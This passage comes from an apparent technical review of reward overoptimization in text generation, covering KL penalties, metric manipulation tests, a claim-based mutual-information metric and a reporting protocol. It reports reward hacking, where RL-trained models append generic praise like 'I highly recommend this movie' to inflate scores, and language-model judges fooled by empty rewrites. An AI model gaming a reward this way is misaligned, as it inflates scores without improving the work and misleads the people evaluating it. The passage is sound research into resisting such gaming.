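Without the limit, the reward rose sharply, and the model learned to add phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Perplexity rose too, but it also rose after supervised training on real reviews, so higher perplexity alone isn't a reliable sign of bad writing. The loss of variety is a clearer warning, because supervised training increased variety.

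Limiting how far a model drifts from its starting point doesn't replace a separate check. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. At the same distance from the starting model, the larger network's score was no better with the penalty than without it. The penalty can also do harm if the starting model is poor at the task. On two of the tasks Ramamurthy and colleagues tried, it pushed models towards repeating parts of their input, and starting from a supervised model reduced the problem.

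Correcting for length isn't enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop quality from falling as models drifted, and may have made the fall worse.

### Metrics designed to resist gaming

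A metric can agree well with people on ordinary texts and still be easy to manipulate. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing texts in ways that add no information, such as appending empty sentences, rephrasing, or making every claim sound stronger. They ran 30 tests across seven datasets, and a metric failed a test if its average score rose significantly.

They also built metrics meant to pass. The most reliable one breaks the reference into separate claims and asks a language model whether the output supports each of them. It then does the same with the reference for an unrelated input and subtracts the result:

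$$S = T(\text{output, own reference}) - T(\text{output, unrelated reference}),$$

where $T$ measures how well the output supports the claims. Generic content earns nothing on average because it supports both references equally. Suppose every summary ends with "Tuesday". The guess matches its own reference one time in five, but it matches an unrelated reference just as often, so the expected gain is zero, unlike with ROUGE-L or METEOR.

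This difference estimates mutual information, a measure of how much the output reveals about its reference. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting a text without adding information can't increase its mutual information with the reference.

| Metric | Peer reviews, set 1 | Peer reviews, set 2 | Summaries | Medical answers | Manipulation tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | not tested |
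| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Four language-model judges | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 18 to 26 of 30 |
| Claim-based metric | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0 of 30 |

The judges' scores correlate best with human ratings (middle columns), but the judges fail most of the manipulation tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 tests as an ordinary judge and none when it supplied the answers for the claim-based metric, so the metric's resistance to manipulation comes from the comparison, not from a better language model.

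Training could still exploit the metric, even though it had zero failures in these tests. The theorem covers true mutual information, but the metric uses a language model's estimates of it. If the average score is off by up to $\varepsilon$, an empty change can still raise it by up to $2\varepsilon$, and reinforcement learning would search for texts where the estimates are wrong. Xu and colleagues used fixed manipulations and did not train a model against the metric. They recommend tests in which an adversary searches for weaknesses.

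The metric also depends on the reference. The contradiction "the doctor never examined the sick patients" should score badly because it doesn't support the reference's claim. But a summary that adds "and charged them twice" still supports that claim, and the formula doesn't penalise the addition. Catching invented details still requires checking the summary against the source.

### Sharing methods without sharing the metric

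Xu and colleagues suggest that metrics like theirs could also serve as rewards. Training on such a metric may well produce better models than training on ROUGE-L, but the metric would no longer be an independent check on those models.

Gehrmann supports his call for shared methods with a citation analysis of research on rewards and research on metrics, which found that fewer than 10 percent of the papers cited in either field came from the other. To show what reward researchers might be missing, he tried CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a hard test for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59 percent from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71 and 77 percent.

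He opposes fully merging the two fields because, if a few benchmarks both guide training and judge its results, models can specialise in whatever those benchmarks measure. For a single experiment, this means deciding in advance which scores may influence the model and which may only test it.

### A reporting protocol

A paper that trains on ROUGE-L can make its evidence much easier to judge by reporting the following:

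1. Name the exact reward, including the ROUGE-L variant, stemming, the share of the supervised loss and any limit on drift.
2. Give the software package, version and settings for every metric, and say which known cases the team used to test the scorer.
3. Score the starting model and a supervised baseline trained on the same data, using the same code as for the final model.
4. Report average output length for every model and the references, with precision and recall shown separately.
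5. State which score chose the checkpoint and settings, how many options it chose from, and whether the baseline had as many tries.
6. Repeat training with several random seeds, and give a confidence interval for the difference between models on the same test inputs.
7. Show people a random sample of outputs in random order without naming the models, and ask about accuracy against the source separately from readability. If people truly prefer one model 60 percent of the time, a study needs about 200 pairs without ties for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.
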